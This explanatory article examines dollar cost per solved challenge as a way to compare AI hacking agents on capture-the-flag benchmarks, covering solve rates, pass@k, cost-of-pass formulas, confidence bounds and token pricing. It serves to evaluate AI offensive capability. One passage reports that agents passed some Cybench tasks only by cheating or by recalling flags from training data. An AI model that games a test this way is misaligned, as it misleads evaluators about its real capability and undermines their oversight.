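# Dollar cost per solved challenge as a way to compare AI hacking agents

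## Capture-the-flag tests and the solve rate

Cost per solved challenge is the money spent on an AI hacking agent's language model for each security exercise the agent solves. The exercises are capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, in which the solver has to find a hidden string of text, the flag, by decoding, taking apart or breaking into a deliberately weak program or file. AI companies, universities and government institutes use sets of these challenges to test how well agents can hack. They usually publish the solve rate, which is the share of challenges or attempts that ended with the correct flag. Some evaluators also publish the total cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes, and a few compare that figure with the pay of a human professional.

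The first CTF contest was held at the DEF CON hacker convention in 1993, according to *An Empirical Evaluation of LLMs for Solving Offensive Security Challenges* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The AI tests use the "jeopardy" format, in which each challenge stands alone. The usual categories are cryptography, web security, forensics, reverse engineering (working out what a program does from its compiled form), exploiting memory errors, and a miscellaneous category. The format is attractive for automatic testing because a checker only has to compare two strings to mark an answer.

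In one easy challenge from picoCTF, a contest for high-school students, the player has to find the flag in a file without running the file. Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues gave this challenge to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, in their 2023 workshop paper *Language Agents as Hackers*. GPT-4 listed the folder's contents, checked that the machine had a standard tool for extracting readable text from files, then ran the tool and kept only the lines containing "picoCTF", which is how the contest's flags begin.

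A language model only produces text, so it needs software, called a harness, to operate a computer. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure as a loop with three parts. At step t, the model reads its memory mₜ and returns a response containing an action aₜ, typically one shell command. The harness executes aₜ in a sandboxed computer, which changes the computer's state from sₜ₋₁ to sₜ and yields an observation oₜ, for instance an error message or the contents of a file. The response and observation then go into the memory mₜ₊₁, which the model reads at the next step. Providers charge for the text the model reads and writes by the token, a unit that can be a short word or a piece of a longer one. Each turn of the loop therefore costs money, even if it makes no progress toward the flag.

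A run is one attempt at one challenge, from a fresh start until the challenge is solved or the attempt is stopped. In the harness that Shao and Chen's group built, a run ended when the correct flag appeared, when the model called a "give up" tool, when the conversation grew too long for the model to take in, or after 30 rounds. The group added the "give up" tool to save money, because without it the models kept repeating in different words that they could make no further progress. Other harnesses use different limits. Inspect Evals' *InterCode*, a ready-made version of one popular test, by default stops a run after three wrong submissions or 50 messages, and some evaluators set a limit in dollars.

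### Three public benchmarks

Most published measurements use one of three collections of challenges. Yang and Prabhakar's group built InterCode-CTF, which has 100 picoCTF tasks at high-school level. Its makers took an average of 3.5 minutes to solve each one. *NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024) is harder, with 200 university-level challenges from the qualifying rounds and finals of CSAW, New York University's annual security contest.

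Cybench consists of 40 professional-level tasks from four competitions held between 2022 and 2024. It rates each task's difficulty by first solve time, which is how long the fastest human team took in the original contest. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes, so solved tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

Scores on the same benchmark often cover different tasks. Inspect Evals runs 78 of the 100 InterCode-CTF tasks because the other 22 need internet access. Published Cybench results cover 40, 39 or 33 challenges, depending on who ran the benchmark.

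### Solve rate and pass@k

With one run per challenge, the share of runs solved equals the share of challenges solved. With several runs per challenge, the two can differ. For example, an agent that attempts each of ten challenges three times and succeeds exactly once on each has solved all of the challenges but succeeded in only a third of its runs.

The more generous count is usually called pass@k, and it treats a challenge as solved if at least one of k runs finds the flag. If each run succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of a pass is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. An agent that solves a challenge one time in five thus has a pass@1 of 20% and a pass@10 of about 89% on it. The increase comes entirely from paying for up to ten runs of the same agent.

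Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, measured the effect of repeated runs on 85 InterCode-CTF tasks. GPT-4 solved 40 tasks with one run each and 53 with ten, while GPT-4o went from 26 to 43. OpenAI's o1-preview had the best single-run score, 49, but the group left it out of the ten-run test because of the computing cost. GPT-4 therefore solved more tasks than o1-preview when it had ten runs to o1-preview's one, but fewer when each had one run. These scores don't show which of the two would solve more tasks for the same amount of money.

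The number of runs also changed a ranking on Cybench. With one run per task, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 17.5% of the 40 tasks and GPT-4o solved 12.5%, a gap of two tasks. When Zhang and colleagues took the best of three runs, both models solved 17.5%.

The solve rate also doesn't measure how much effort went into failed attempts. According to Yang and colleagues, GPT-4's original 40 solves on InterCode-CTF took 3.9 turns on average, while each of the 60 unsolved tasks used all ten turns allowed. That is roughly 156 turns for the solved tasks and 600 for the unsolved ones, so about four fifths of all turns went to runs that scored nothing. Models also fail in different ways. On NYU CTF Bench, Anthropic's Claude 3 gave up in 53% of its failures and ran out of rounds in 43%, whereas a quarter of GPT-4's failures were wrong answers. Giving up and running out of rounds both score zero,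 although a model that gives up early may have used very few rounds.

### Reasoning models and the saturation of the public sets

The solve rate was an adequate measure while models solved few challenges and evaluators could afford to run them all. Reasoning models, which are trained to write out long intermediate reasoning before they act or answer, made the spending harder to ignore. OpenAI released an early one, o1-preview, in September 2024. Cybench had limited every model to 2,000 output tokens per response, but raised the limit to 32,768 for o1-preview because it often returned nothing under the lower limit. Even with the higher limit, o1-preview solved 10% of the tasks, fewer than GPT-4o.

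On other set-ups reasoning models did better, at widely different prices. Princeton's *Cybench* leaderboard from early 2025 puts the token bill beside the score:

| Model | Challenges solved (of 40) | Token cost |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 25% | $5.88 (provisional price) |
| o1-preview | 20% | $117.89 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20% | $12.90 |
| GPT-4.5 | 17.5% | $265.89 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 17.5% | $16.95 |

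OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model, ranks first, though its price was still an assumption when Princeton made the table. The other four models score within one challenge of each other, and most of these scores come from a single run through the set, so their order could easily be luck. Their costs, however, differ by a factor of twenty. Long reasoning explains only part of this difference, since GPT-4.5, the most expensive model, is not a reasoning model.

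InterCode-CTF was the first of these tests on which scores approached the maximum. By December 2024, Turtayev and colleagues had solved 81 of their 85 tasks, with up to five attempts at each, using an agent in which GPT-4o wrote the commands and o1-preview supplied a plan partway through. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini in place of GPT-4o, the agent still solved 71. To check whether the models might have seen the tasks in training, the group asked an agent to submit flags without solving anything. It got nine right, but the check was inconclusive because several of those tasks were so simple.

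Cybench remained difficult for about another year. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, reports in *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* that the top score rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. Most models stayed below 25% through late 2024, and the fastest gains came in the second half of 2025. Irregular cautions that public challenges end up in training data, which can inflate these scores.

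Solve rates reported in 2026 are close to the maximum. Kassianik and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, report 94.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 39 challenges, averaged over three runs. AI World's *Cybench, a yardstick AI outgrew* (2026) gives a reported 100% on the first attempt for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In October 2026, *CT0* (2026) listed 27 of 33 challenges solved for GPT-5.5 and 28 for alias3, a model made by Alias Robotics, the security firm that did the comparison. Both figures are pass@3, with up to 300 interactions and $40 of spending per challenge.

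GPT-5.5 solves 94% of challenges in one test and 82% in another, although the lower figure counts the best of three runs. Counting the best run can only raise a score, so the difference must come from the choice of challenges, the harness, the limits or chance. It is much larger than the one-challenge gap between GPT-5.5 and alias3. For its main results, *CT0* therefore scores the 171 guided subtasks of Cybench's 40 tasks instead of whole challenges. It allows one attempt at each subtask under a small budget, and the strongest model tested for comparison reaches only 56.1%.

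Human contests are under the same pressure. *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026), by the security firm Include Security, gives a first-hand account of the CTF at BSidesSF, a San Francisco conference. In 2025 only the winning team came close to solving every challenge. A year later 16 teams solved them all, and the top ten had automated the whole process. Speed breaks ties, so winning requires more agents, better models and faster machines, all of which cost money. The winners ran several models at once, with a small one to solve the easiest challenges quickly and a slow, expensive one for the hard ones. The firm's own player solved almost everything with a $100-a-month subscription but finished far outside the top ten.

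Only the best models have saturated capture-the-flag tests, and only on public challenges of easy or medium difficulty. Include Security notes that agents cannot solve most challenges at harder contests such as hxp and DEF CON on their own. Many open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own hardware, also score far below the maximum. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports that Meta's Llama 4 Maverick solved 7 of Cybench's 40 challenges and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder solved 10, even with ten runs at each challenge. InterCode-CTF has long been too easy to test the leading models, but researchers still use it for small ones. *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026), for example, uses it for models that run on local machines.

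The solve rate also depends on how the test is set up. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) compared several harnesses on 33 Cybench challenges under strict controls against cheating, and found 16 that no harness solved. Such controls are useful because an agent can pass a challenge by cheating. On 5 of the 23 Cybench tasks in *Every Model Cheats* (2026), every pass under the ordinary instructions came from cheating.

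When two models have the same score near the maximum, that score can hide differences in both skill and cost. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, GPT-5.5 and the April version of Mythos Preview looked close because many of the tests observers first used to compare them were nearly saturated, although Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits. Evaluators keep building harder challenges, which can reveal such differences in skill. But solve rates on harder challenges still don't measure cost, which can differ just as much between two models with mid-range scores.

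On 5 November 2026, Vals AI's *CyberBench v1.1* (2026), a related test in which models find and patch security bugs, listed Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Flash at 75.36% and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 at 75.24%. The average test took about half an hour with either model, but it cost $0.05 with MiMo and $2.13 with Kimi, roughly forty times as much. A comparison by solve rate alone would omit this difference in cost.

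## How cost per solved challenge is calculated

Vals AI's costs for MiMo and Kimi are averages per test, including tests the model failed. The cost per pass was therefore somewhat higher, at about 7 cents for MiMo and $2.83 for Kimi. This gap widens as successes become rarer. If a model succeeds once in fifty attempts, each success costs fifty times as much as an attempt.

On 18 December 2025, Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposed that evaluators publish the expected cost per success alongside the solve rate. This is total spending divided by the number of successes. If a model solves a challenge in 1% of runs and each run costs $1, a success costs $100 on average. Many attackers could afford that, even though a 1% solve rate sounds harmless.

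Few developers reported costs at the time. Irregular names two exceptions, both in system cards, which AI companies publish to describe a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the mean cost of a trial and of a successful trial on one security benchmark. OpenAI's updated card for GPT-5.2 gave the average cost per success on Irregular's challenges.

Irregular still uses the measure. Its *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 solved more challenges than GPT-5.4 on Irregular's set of multi-step attack scenarios, at a lower cost per success. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had an average cost per success about the same as or slightly higher than GPT-5.5's.

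The original proposal illustrates the calculation with an unnamed leading model on two of Irregular's private challenges. In one, the agent has to exploit a cryptographic scheme that a programmer has used incorrectly. The other is a network attack that combines lateral movement (getting from one compromised machine to others) with a "1-day" (a software flaw that is already public).

| Challenge | Solve rate (share of runs) | Mean cost per run | Mean cost of solved runs | Expected cost per success |
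|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Network attack | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

The network attack's solve rate is more than twice that of the cryptography challenge, but each success costs more than four times as much. Part of the cost difference arises because Irregular allowed 1,000 iterations per run on the network attack and 100 on the cryptography challenge.

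Irregular argues that evaluators should treat a challenge as practically solved once an agent has even a slim chance of solving it at a manageable cost. Whether $965 is manageable depends on who is paying and whether they lose anything besides the money spent on tokens when an attempt fails.

### Cost-of-pass and the frontier

Eight months before Irregular's proposal, Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, derived the same figure from the economics of production. They treat a language model as a producer whose output is sometimes defective. For a given model and problem, let C be the expected cost of one attempt and R the probability that the attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent, the first success takes 1/R attempts on average. The expected cost of a correct answer, which the group calls cost-of-pass, is therefore

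v = C / R

Irregular's definition gives the same number. N runs cost about N × C in total and produce about N × R successes, so the cost per success is about C / R.

To estimate C, Erol and colleagues multiply the number of tokens the model reads and writes by the provider's prices and add any other charges. To estimate R, they run the model eight times on each problem. Cheaper tokens, fewer tokens per attempt and a higher probability of success all lower v. Halving the token price lowers v as much as doubling the probability of success, so a drop in v doesn't by itself show that a model has become more capable.

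Buyers can use different models for different problems, so the group defines the frontier as the lowest v of any available model on a given problem. If one model has a v of $4, another has a v of $9 and a third never solves the problem, the frontier is $4. At constant prices, a new model can only lower the frontier or leave it unchanged, because the old models remain available.

Erol and colleagues also include a human expert among the options when they take the minimum. They assume that a qualified expert practically always succeeds, so the expert's v is the pay for the time the problem takes. An expert who charges $3 would lower the frontier in the example from $4 to $3. Including the expert also keeps the frontier finite on problems that no model can solve. They acknowledge that experts may not be near-perfect on extremely hard problems, where one would have to measure their success rate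 too.

The cost for a set of problems is the average of the cheapest option's cost on each problem. This assumes that the buyer already knows which option is cheapest for each problem. Someone facing an unfamiliar challenge doesn't, and may first have to pay for failed attempts by the wrong model.

Cost-of-pass can also be misleadingly low on multiple-choice tests. A model that picks one of four options at random is right a quarter of the time, so its v is only four times the price of a very short answer. Erol and colleagues instructed a small model to answer at random on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It cost $0.0002 per correct answer, compared with $8.07 for the best model that was trying to answer correctly, with the human expert as a fallback. An agent can't realistically guess a flag, but one that remembers a flag from its training data or finds the answer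 by cheating would get a similarly meaningless low cost.

### What the mean cost of solved runs leaves out

The mean cost of solved runs understates the cost of a success because it excludes spending on failed runs. For Irregular's cryptography challenge, that mean was $2.87.

Researchers who compare optimisation algorithms have had the same problem for decades, because an algorithm that searches for the best value of a function can get stuck and need a restart. Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016), in *COCO*, trace their version of the all-runs measure to a paper from 1997. They count function evaluations instead of dollars, and they split the expected cost into two parts. If S is the mean cost of a successful run and F the mean cost of a failed one, then

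v = S + F × (1 − R) / R

The fraction (1 − R) / R is the average number of failed runs before a success. For the cryptography challenge it is about 58, and Irregular's figures imply that a failed run costs $3.83 on average, so about $221 of the $224 pays for failed runs. For the network attack, about 23 failed runs at roughly $41.60 each cost about $958, and the successful run adds $7.15.

Solved runs cost less because the model stops when it reaches the goal, whereas many failed runs continue up to the limit. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) found that successful runs also ended earlier than failed ones on tasks using scientific software. Across groups of tasks, pass rate and median run length had a correlation of −0.65, so groups with lower pass rates tended to have longer runs.

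The mean cost of solved runs also does not depend on how often the model succeeds. If the model solved the cryptography challenge in half of its runs, and the mean costs of solved and failed runs did not change, the expected cost per success would fall from $224 to $6.70, but the mean cost of solved runs would still be $2.87.

The mean cost of solved runs can rise when a model improves. For example, a model with a $10 limit per run might solve five of 100 runs at $1 each and spend the full $10 on each of the others. Its solved runs cost $1 on average, and its expected cost per success is $191. If a better version also solves five of the harder runs at $9 each, the mean cost of solved runs rises to $5, while the expected cost per success falls to $95.

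One shortcut is to divide the mean cost of solved runs by the solve rate. Optimisation researchers call this measure SP1, and *Benchmarking Feature-based Algorithm Selection Systems for Black-box Numerical Optimization* (2021) notes that it assumes failed runs cost as much as successful ones. It has the advantage of not depending on the limit on failed runs. The shortcut gives a tolerable $169 instead of $224 on Irregular's cryptography challenge, but $172 instead of $965 on the network attack, because failed runs there cost almost six times as much as solved ones.

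### The spread behind the average

An expected cost of $224 is an average over many people who each keep trying until they succeed. Most of them would pay much less or much more. The chance that n independent runs all fail is (1 − R)ⁿ, as in the pass@k formula. On the cryptography challenge, half of these people would succeed within 41 runs, which cost about $156. One in twenty would still have no flag after 175 runs and about $667, and one in a hundred would have none after 269 runs and about $1,025.

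The few people who need unusually many runs raise the average cost above what most people pay. A budget of exactly $224 covers 58 runs and gives a 63% chance of success. On the network attack, half of people succeed within 17 runs (about $683), but one in twenty still hasn't succeeded after 71 (about $2,850). When solve rates are low, about half of people succeed by the time they have spent 0.7 times the expected cost, and about 95% by three times that cost.

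Erol and colleagues acknowledge that v does not show this spread. An agent that always succeeds and costs $224 a run has the same v as the model on Irregular's cryptography challenge. The two are nearly interchangeable for an attacker with thousands of targets, because good and bad luck average out. Someone with one target and $300 is clearly better off with the reliable agent.

### When runs are not independent

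These calculations require every run to have the same chance of success, whatever happened in earlier runs. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks for AI agents, gives the precise condition that attempts must be independent and identically distributed, given the task and a fixed configuration of the agent. Fresh starts of the same agent on an unchanged challenge nearly meet this condition. An agent that keeps notes from failed runs doesn't meet it, and its chances may improve over later runs. The chances may get worse if the target changes in response to failed attempts, as a defended system might.

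A more common violation is applying a solve rate measured over many challenges to a single challenge. Suppose a model solves half the challenges in a set in 3.4% of runs and never solves the other half. Its overall solve rate is 1.7%, the same as on Irregular's cryptography challenge. If every run had a 1.7% chance of success, 175 runs would all fail about one time in twenty. But for a challenge picked at random from this set, they all fail about half the time. Each failure makes it more likely that the model can't solve the challenge, so the overall rate increasingly overstates the chance that the next run will succeed.

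Agents' chances of success vary widely from task to task. In one *Bank-World* setting, an Opus model made eight attempts at each of 25 tasks. It passed six tasks every time and never passed eight others. Both results together would be practically impossible if every task had the same chance of success.

The scientific-software tasks show how much this reduces the value of retrying. In three attempts per task, the agent solved 838 tasks at least once, or 27.9% of the set. It solved 383 of them once, 326 twice and 129 three times, so about 16% of all attempts succeeded. If every task had the same success rate, three attempts would have solved about 40% of the tasks at least once, and only about a dozen all three times. Instead, many of the extra attempts went to tasks that the agent had already solved or had little chance of solving.

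*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) studied the same effect over many more attempts, using results from the Pythia family of models on 128 competition maths problems. On each problem, the chance of still having no correct answer fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as expected if attempts are independent. Averaged over all the problems, it fell much more slowly, following a power law. The paper showed mathematically that this happens when enough problems have success probabilities very close to zero. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives a similar power law as a step toward calculating how many problems a given budget will solve.

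Suppose the success probabilities of a set of problems are spread evenly between 0 and 1. After k attempts at each problem, the unsolved share is 1/(k + 1), so 9% remain after ten attempts and 1% after a hundred. If every problem had a success probability of one half, only 0.1% would remain after ten attempts. With the even spread, every problem with a nonzero success probability has a finite cost, but the average of C/R over all problems is infinite because the problems with probabilities near zero are so expensive.

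### Zero successes and few successes

If a model never solves a challenge, the formula divides by zero. Erol and colleagues set v to infinity in this case to mark the task as infeasible for the model. Hansen and colleagues leave the cost undefined, since someone who restarts until the first success would never stop. But a model that failed in every run of a test might still succeed in a later run.

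Medical statisticians have a simple rule for estimating the risk of an event that has not happened yet, such as a complication that no patient has had. If none of n patients has had the complication and n is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is 3/n (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995, *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*). This is because, if the true probability were higher than 3/n, all n patients would avoid the complication less than 5% of the time.

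By this "rule of three", if all n hacking runs fail, the success rate R is probably no higher than 3/n. The cost per success v, which is C/R, is then probably at least n × C / 3, or a third of the money spent. For example, a hundred failed runs at $3.81 each cost $381 and show only that a success probably costs more than $127.

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact upper limit on R for fewer runs, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n) after n failures. After ten failures the limit is 26%, so a success probably costs at least as much as 3.9 runs, or 39% of the money spent on the ten.

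Irregular asks evaluators to state how much they spent on unsolved challenges, because a task that remains unsolved after $10,000 is very different from one they abandoned after $2. If each sum paid for dozens of runs, the rule of three gives a lower bound on the cost per success of about $3,300 for the first task and 67 cents for the second.

Irregular also regards zero successes as a likely capability threshold, but this is justified only with many runs. A model that succeeds in 1% of runs has a 74% chance of failing 30 runs in a row, so a change from no successes to one can easily be luck.

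These limits are not estimates of the cost and are unsuitable for ranking models. If an evaluator spends $30 on one model and $3,000 on another, and every run fails, the models' limits are $10 and $1,000, a difference that reflects only the evaluator's spending.

A limit that looks cautious on its own can also backfire when reused in a further calculation, as *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several such limits compounds their pessimism. Adding up the limits for ten unsolved challenges would therefore not give a sound limit for the whole set.

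Treating zero successes as an infinite cost can distort results when there are only a few runs. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time at 2 cents an attempt, its true v is 20 cents. In eight runs, though, it has a 43% chance of never succeeding, and Erol and colleagues' method would then use the human expert's price for that problem.

The effect is visible in the researchers' confidence intervals, which they calculated by randomly resampling the recorded runs 10,000 times. On GPQA-Diamond, the frontier cost with Llama-3.1-8B and a human expert is $18.58, which is below the entire 95% interval of $23.11 to $28.09. This is probably because a problem solved in one of eight runs loses that success in about a third of the resamples, and its cost then rises to the expert's price. When the researchers ranked the models by the midpoints of the intervals instead, only one of the top three places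 changed.

Even with a few successes, the range of plausible costs is wide. Irregular doesn't state how many runs its examples are based on. If the 1.7% success rate came from one success in 59 runs, the exact 95% interval for the expected cost would be about $42 to $8,900. With ten successes in 590 runs, it would be about $120 to $470. Hansen and colleagues point out that even four successes in 15 runs are not significantly different from none in 15 at the 5% level, although the formula gives an expected cost equal to that of 3.75 runs for four successes and no finite cost for none.

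The precision of the estimate depends mainly on the number of successes, and each success costs v on average. Ten successes would cost an evaluator about $2,240 on the cryptography challenge and $9,650 on the network attack, which helps explain why published samples are small. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which worked with Irregular on the tests, says in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that its samples are too small to estimate true success rates precisely. It also found that the cost per success changes with the budget allowed for each run.

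### Combining the costs of several challenges

Evaluators usually want one figure for a whole benchmark, and how they combine results across challenges can decide which model looks cheaper. Suppose models A and B each attempt ten challenges once. Both solve the first nine for $1 each. A also solves the tenth, for $50, while B gives up on it after spending $2.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
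| Tasks solved | 10 | 9 |
| Pooled cost (all spending ÷ all solves) | $5.90 | $1.22 |
| Average of the per-task costs | $5.90 | infinite |
| Cost per solve on the nine shared tasks | $1.00 | $1.00 |

A's pooled cost is almost five times B's, but only because B gave up on the hard task. B was no cheaper on any task it solved. Averaging the per-task costs reverses the ranking, because B's one unsolved task makes its average infinite.

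The two models cost the same on the nine tasks that both solved. This comparison is fair if it includes any failed runs on those nine tasks, but it leaves out the one task on which the models differ. It also becomes less informative with more models, because the shared set includes only tasks that the weakest model can solve. The per-task costs show that A spent $48 more than B and got one more flag.

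Erol and colleagues avoid the infinite average by counting each unsolved task at a human expert's price, which makes the ranking depend on an estimate of human pay. If an expert would solve the tenth task for $100, A's average is $5.90 and B's is $10.90. If the expert charges $30, both averages are $3.90, because hiring the expert for that task is then cheaper than using A.

Their results on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest with 30 problems a year, show how large the effect can be. Llama-3.1-8B cost about $0.0002 per attempt and succeeded 12.5% of the time, so its pooled cost was under a fifth of a cent per correct answer. OpenAI's o3-mini cost about 2 cents per attempt and succeeded 77% of the time, so its pooled cost was more than ten times as high. With the human expert included at $20 a problem, however, the average is $15.33 for Llama and $2.03 for o3-mini.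 Llama's average comes to $15.33 if the expert has to solve 23 of the 30 problems.

Pooling also gives easy challenges more weight, even if the model never gives up. If each run costs $1 and a model solves one challenge in 50% of runs and another in 2%, the expected costs per solve are $2 and $50. Running each challenge 100 times would cost $200 and produce 52 solves on average, for a pooled cost of $3.85 per solve, but 50 of those solves would be of the easy challenge. Running each challenge only until it is solved would cost $52 on average, or $26 per challenge.

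Hansen and colleagues don't average costs across different functions, because one much harder case would dominate the result. They note that one could average the logarithms instead. This would lower A's figure to $1.48, but B's unsolved task would still have no cost to include. They prefer a curve showing the share of all tasks, including unsolved ones, that are solved within each budget. The curves for A and B both reach 90% at $1. A's rises to 100% at $50, while B's stays at 90%.

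Such a curve requires a separate cost for each task, so each task must be run repeatedly. *Automated Algorithm Selection on Continuous Black-Box Problems By Combining Exploratory Landscape Analysis* (2017) recommends at least five to ten runs per problem, with a separate evaluation of each. That is enough for challenges that a model solves often, but if it solves a challenge in only 1.7% of runs, ten runs would all fail 84% of the time.

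## What makes up the inference bill and how it has fallen

Most of the measured cost of a run is the bill from the company that hosts the model. This provider charges separate prices for input (the text the model reads) and output (the text it writes). Many providers also give a discount on cached input, which is text they have already processed in an earlier request. *WorkFactory* (2026), which turns professional work into training tasks for agents, calculates the bill from these three prices. With prices P in dollars per million tokens, a run costs

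C = (fresh input × P_in + cached input × P_cache + output × P_out) / 1,000,000

Providers often hide a reasoning model's intermediate reasoning but still charge for it as output. *WorkFactory* points out that the output count already includes these tokens, so an evaluator who adds them separately counts their cost twice. Hidden reasoning probably explains why o1-preview often returned nothing under Cybench's original limit of 2,000 output tokens, since the model could use up the limit before it began its answer.

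Output is much more expensive than input. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, according to Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta*. An agent reads far more than it writes, however, and much of what it reads is text it has read before. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the bill for coding agents at the list prices of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, with the model set to think a little (low effort) or as much as possible (max effort):

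| | Fresh input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens, low effort | 6.6% | 89.9% | 3.6% |
| Share of cost, low effort | 19.6% | 26.8% | 53.6% |
| Share of tokens, max effort | 3.1% | 94.4% | 2.5% |
| Share of cost, max effort | 12.3% | 37.6% | 50.0% |

Output makes up about 3% of the tokens and half of the cost. These shares imply that a cached input token costs a tenth as much as a fresh one, and that an output token costs five times as much as a fresh input token. Without the cache discount, the low-effort runs would have cost 3.4 times as much and the max-effort runs 4.4 times as much. Hacking agents similarly run commands and read the results in a loop, but their mix of tokens may differ, for instance if a tool prints thousands of lines of decompiled code.

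### Why long runs are expensive

A language model keeps no record of earlier requests, so the harness resends the whole transcript at every turn. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, the model processes 2,000 tokens on the first turn, 4,000 on the second and 100,000 on the fiftieth. The total over n turns is 2,000 × n(n + 1)/2 tokens. For 50 turns, that is 2.55 million tokens, although the final transcript has only 100,000. At an illustrative price of $3 per million tokens, the input costs $7.65.

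Caching removes most of this cost. If repeated text costs a tenth of the normal price, the 100,000 new tokens cost $0.30 and the 2.45 million repeated ones about $0.74, for an input total of about $1.04. If the model writes 500 of the 2,000 tokens in each turn, output adds about $0.38 at $15 per million tokens.

Even with caching, the cost grows faster than the number of turns. A run that finds the flag on turn 10 reads 110,000 tokens. A failed run that continues to turn 50 costs about 23 times as much in input, or 12 times as much with caching. This helps explain why failed runs on Irregular's network attack cost almost six times as much as solved ones.

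Harnesses can limit this growth by replacing a long transcript with a summary. The one in *Beyond Success Rate* did so when the transcript filled 90% of the model's context window. But a cache only covers text that matches the start of an earlier request, so the provider charges full price for the new summary the first time the model reads it. Cached text also expires after a while, and a request sent to a different provider can't use the first provider's cache. *Beyond Success Rate* sent requests for some models through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes them to hosting companies. Most of these requests used the cache to some extent, but the share of misses varied from run to run, so two runs with the same number of tokens can have quite different bills.

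### Whose prices, and what they leave out

Evaluators take their prices from different sources. *Beyond Success Rate* used either the provider's record of charges or a sheet of prices per token. For models on OpenRouter, it averaged the prices of one main provider and two back-ups, so the reported cost may not match what any one provider would charge. When *WorkFactory* had no matching price for a model, it used the price of another version or a common price for models of that size. The common price makes it easier to compare how many tokens models use, but the resulting cost is no longer what a buyer would pay.

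List prices can also overstate the real bill. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) describes discounts for caching, for large batches of requests that can wait, and for customers who commit to spending a certain amount. Contracts with large companies are mostly secret. Even the list price can be ambiguous. One model in Zhu's data had three prices at its release because its developer offered a launch discount, an aggregator recorded a different price, and resellers charged others.

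A subscription may have no price per token. Include Security's player had a $100-a-month plan with a weekly token limit that was just enough for the whole BSidesSF contest. One week of the plan costs about $23. Additional runs cost the player nothing until the limit was reached, and the plan allowed no more after that. Dividing $23 by the number of solved challenges would give a cost per solve, but a subscriber who used only half of the allowance would pay twice as much per token as one who used all of it.

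Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware pays for the machine whether it is busy or not. If a server costs $10 an hour, a half-hour run costs $5 on its own, or 25 cents if 19 other runs share the server. Market prices roughly indicate the cost per token on a busy machine. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) expect in *The Price of Progress* that providers will sell open-weight models for little more than the cost of the necessary chips, since any competitor can host the same model.

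Published costs usually cover only the model's tokens and sometimes a few paid tools. *Beyond Success Rate* counts the command line and Python as free, and leaves out the servers the agents work on, data storage and the time people spend reviewing results. *WorkFactory* excludes trials that crashed, although a provider would normally charge for the tokens they used. Neither includes the cost of building the harness. Irregular notes that a skilled attacker who invests in good tools may pay less per attempt than the evaluator did, while someone who can't reproduce the evaluator's harness may pay more.

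These omissions matter more as tokens become cheaper. If a run uses $5 of tokens and 10 cents of server time, leaving out the server time understates the total cost by about 2%. If the tokens cost only 5 cents, it understates the total by two thirds.

### Tokens, price and solve rate

The cost of a run is the number of tokens T multiplied by their average price p. The expected cost per success is therefore

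v = T × p / R

where R is the solve rate. A model that uses more tokens can still be cheaper per success if it succeeds often enough. Suppose an ordinary model uses 200,000 tokens per run at an average of $5 per million, so that each run costs $1. If it solves a challenge in 5% of runs, a success costs $20. A reasoning model with the same token price uses four times as many tokens but succeeds in 60% of runs. Each run costs $4 and a success costs $6.67, a third as much.

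On an easier challenge, the ordinary model can be cheaper per success. If it already succeeds in 30% of runs, a success costs $3.33, and the reasoning model would have to succeed in 120% of its runs to match that. Extra tokens lower the cost per success only if they multiply the solve rate by more than they multiply the bill. Two popular ways of using more tokens are to take the most common of several answers and to have the model revise its own answer. Erol and colleagues found that the small gains in accuracy from these methods seldom justified the additional cost.

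The average price per token, p, can change even when the provider's prices don't. In the Kimi K3 runs, p was about a quarter lower at max effort than at low effort because a larger share of the tokens came from the cache. A fall in p between evaluations may therefore only mean that the runs became longer.

### How fast prices have fallen

A model's price usually changes little after release. Zhu collected 21,024 list prices, many from archived web pages, and found that the prices of individual models fell by only 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. But PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze their prices within six weeks in summer 2026.

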